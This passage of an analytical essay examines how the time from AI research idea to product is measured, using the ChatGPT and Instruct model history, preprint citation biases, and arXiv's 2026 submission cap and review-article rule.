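The choice of starting paper changes the estimate more than most publication lags do. ChatGPT came 15 months after the FLAN preprint, 19 months after Natural Instructions, about two years after *Learning from Task Descriptions*, and more than five years after the June 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. There are reasonable arguments for all four starting points, so an author can make AI progress look fast by choosing FLAN or slow by choosing the 2017 paper, without getting a date wrong.

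Searching backwards from a success also tends to lengthen the interval, because almost every method has a predecessor. One study in the medical review started from papers with more than 1,000 citations and looked for the first description of each treatment. The time from that description to the first specific use ranged from 0 to 221 years for the middle half of the cases. Such a range is little help in estimating how long a laboratory needs to develop a treatment today.

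Ignoring failures creates the opposite bias. An idea that never becomes a product has no idea-to-product time, so the average leaves it out and makes the route look quicker and more certain than it was. In 2022 OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions and gave up, and no timeline of ChatGPT measures how long that idea took. The medical review's figures for time to publication have the same problem. The range for studies with negative or inconclusive results extends to infinity, evidently because some were never published.

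Credit for an idea also depends on how quickly its author publishes. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) describes two researchers who independently develop the same method. One posts a preprint immediately, while the other waits for a conference to accept the paper. Readers see the preprint months earlier and may give its author most of the credit, even if both papers later appear at the same conference.

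Researchers analysed 4,392 papers from 16 leading computer science conferences, all of which eventually appeared on arXiv, to see whether early posting goes with more attention. Papers posted before acceptance had about 65% more citations in the following calendar year than papers posted later (95% confidence interval about 41% to 94%), after adjusting for the conference, the authors' standing and the time each paper had been on arXiv. The researchers didn't know every acceptance date, so they counted a paper as early if it was posted no later than 28 days after the submission deadline.

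Feldman and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove that early posting causes more citations. Researchers may post their best papers sooner. Either way, later authors who look for the "first" paper by following citations will tend to find groups that published quickly. Work with a long publication lag is easier to miss. OpenAI's first Instruct model, for example, had no paper to cite for a year.

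Setting a rule before looking at the candidates would reduce these biases. For instance, the rule could be to date the idea from the first public text in which researchers train a language model on written instructions and test it on new tasks. People would still argue about whether a question counts as an instruction, but they couldn't quietly change the rule to suit the answer. The same rule should apply to methods that led to nothing.

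### Was the delay before ChatGPT necessary?

OpenAI's customers had an instruction-following model 22 to 23 months before the public had ChatGPT. The two main readings of that delay lead to different expectations about future products.

One view is that putting a technology into use is slow in itself. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known general case for this view. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption has a different logic from advances in capability, and depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can find new ways to do business. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

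Parts of this history fit that view well. Customers sent few plain requests until OpenAI gave them a model that could answer, and some of ChatGPT's private testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. When OpenAI made the Instruct models the default in January 2022, it warned that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, because it will also follow harmful ones. Teaching it to refuse reliably was still an open research problem.

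The other reading is that OpenAI chose to wait and could have moved faster under pressure. Tuning took too little computation to explain the wait. The company also shelved its chatbot for part of 2022, then launched it within about two weeks of deciding to, possibly because it feared a competitor.

Medicine also offers a comparison. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asks how a 17-year delay could shrink to 17 months in a pandemic. It argues that people can achieve extraordinary things in an extreme crisis, but also that there are reasons for the usual delay. Vaccine developers built on years of earlier research, which complicates the comparison, because the delay is months if counted from the outbreak but much longer if counted from that research. Still, the case is good evidence that a long average delay isn't a fixed minimum.

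Narayanan's argument is mainly about what happens after a technology becomes available, but most of the 22 months passed before the public could use ChatGPT. It then gained a million users in five days, which counts against citing the delay as evidence that users are slow to accept AI, though trying a free website is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a law firm around AI. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that adoption can be slow, especially where safety is critical, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. One chatbot's launch is too small a test to settle that disagreement, because in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply their view to everything people call AI.

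The competition argument also has a weakness. Google had FLAN by September 2021, but for more than a year neither it nor OpenAI hurried to offer the public a chatbot, so having a capable rival was apparently not enough to prompt a launch. If competition did speed up ChatGPT's launch, it was probably because OpenAI's executives thought a rival was about to release something.

The wait during the last few months before ChatGPT looks mostly like a choice, but at least part of the first year looks necessary, because OpenAI needed customers' requests for its RLHF research. More pressure might have shortened the beta, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

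### How publishing has changed since

AI laboratories still commonly withhold their methods and use new models internally before releasing them. Both practices made the Instruct models hard to date.

When a company withholds a method, P is late or missing. In January 2022, for example, OpenAI put off describing how it had trained its API models, and no clear account appeared until late that year. If a company never publishes, outsiders can't calculate R − P, and a dataset based on papers will omit the method or credit it to whoever publishes it first.

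First-use dates leave out internal use, so they are also too late for someone who wants to know when a model began to help its own developers. By John Schulman's account, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 at least four months before its planned release.

Preprints have become harder to interpret because arXiv now receives many more of them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools.

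The cap can delay a preprint directly. If a researcher finishes six papers at once and submits them all, the last two must wait until the third calendar month. Most teams can avoid this, because the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. Large collaborations can share the submissions among their members, as telescoper (2026) points out on an astronomy blog. The blogger wasn't sure whether the limit also covered replacements, but arXiv has a separate rule for those, which allows one a week after a paper's fifth version.

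So far the cap has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. The total might have been higher without the cap, but one month is too short to tell. The cap probably has a modest effect on dating work by large groups and a more serious effect for a prolific researcher working alone, whose preprint dates may now partly reflect a wait to submit.

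More submissions could also mean longer waits for moderation, which would widen the gap between the submission stamp and the day readers can see a paper. Each paper's arXiv number contains a year and a month, but according to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv assigns the number when it announces the paper and never back-dates it. A paper submitted at the end of September can therefore have an October number.

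Papers usually appear on arXiv before peer review, but The Decoder reports that computer science review articles must now be submitted with proof of acceptance. Under this rule, the survey *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* would have to pass peer review first, so its arXiv date would be months later than under the old rule. Comparing that date with the arXiv date of a 2023 survey would then mean comparing different stages of publication.
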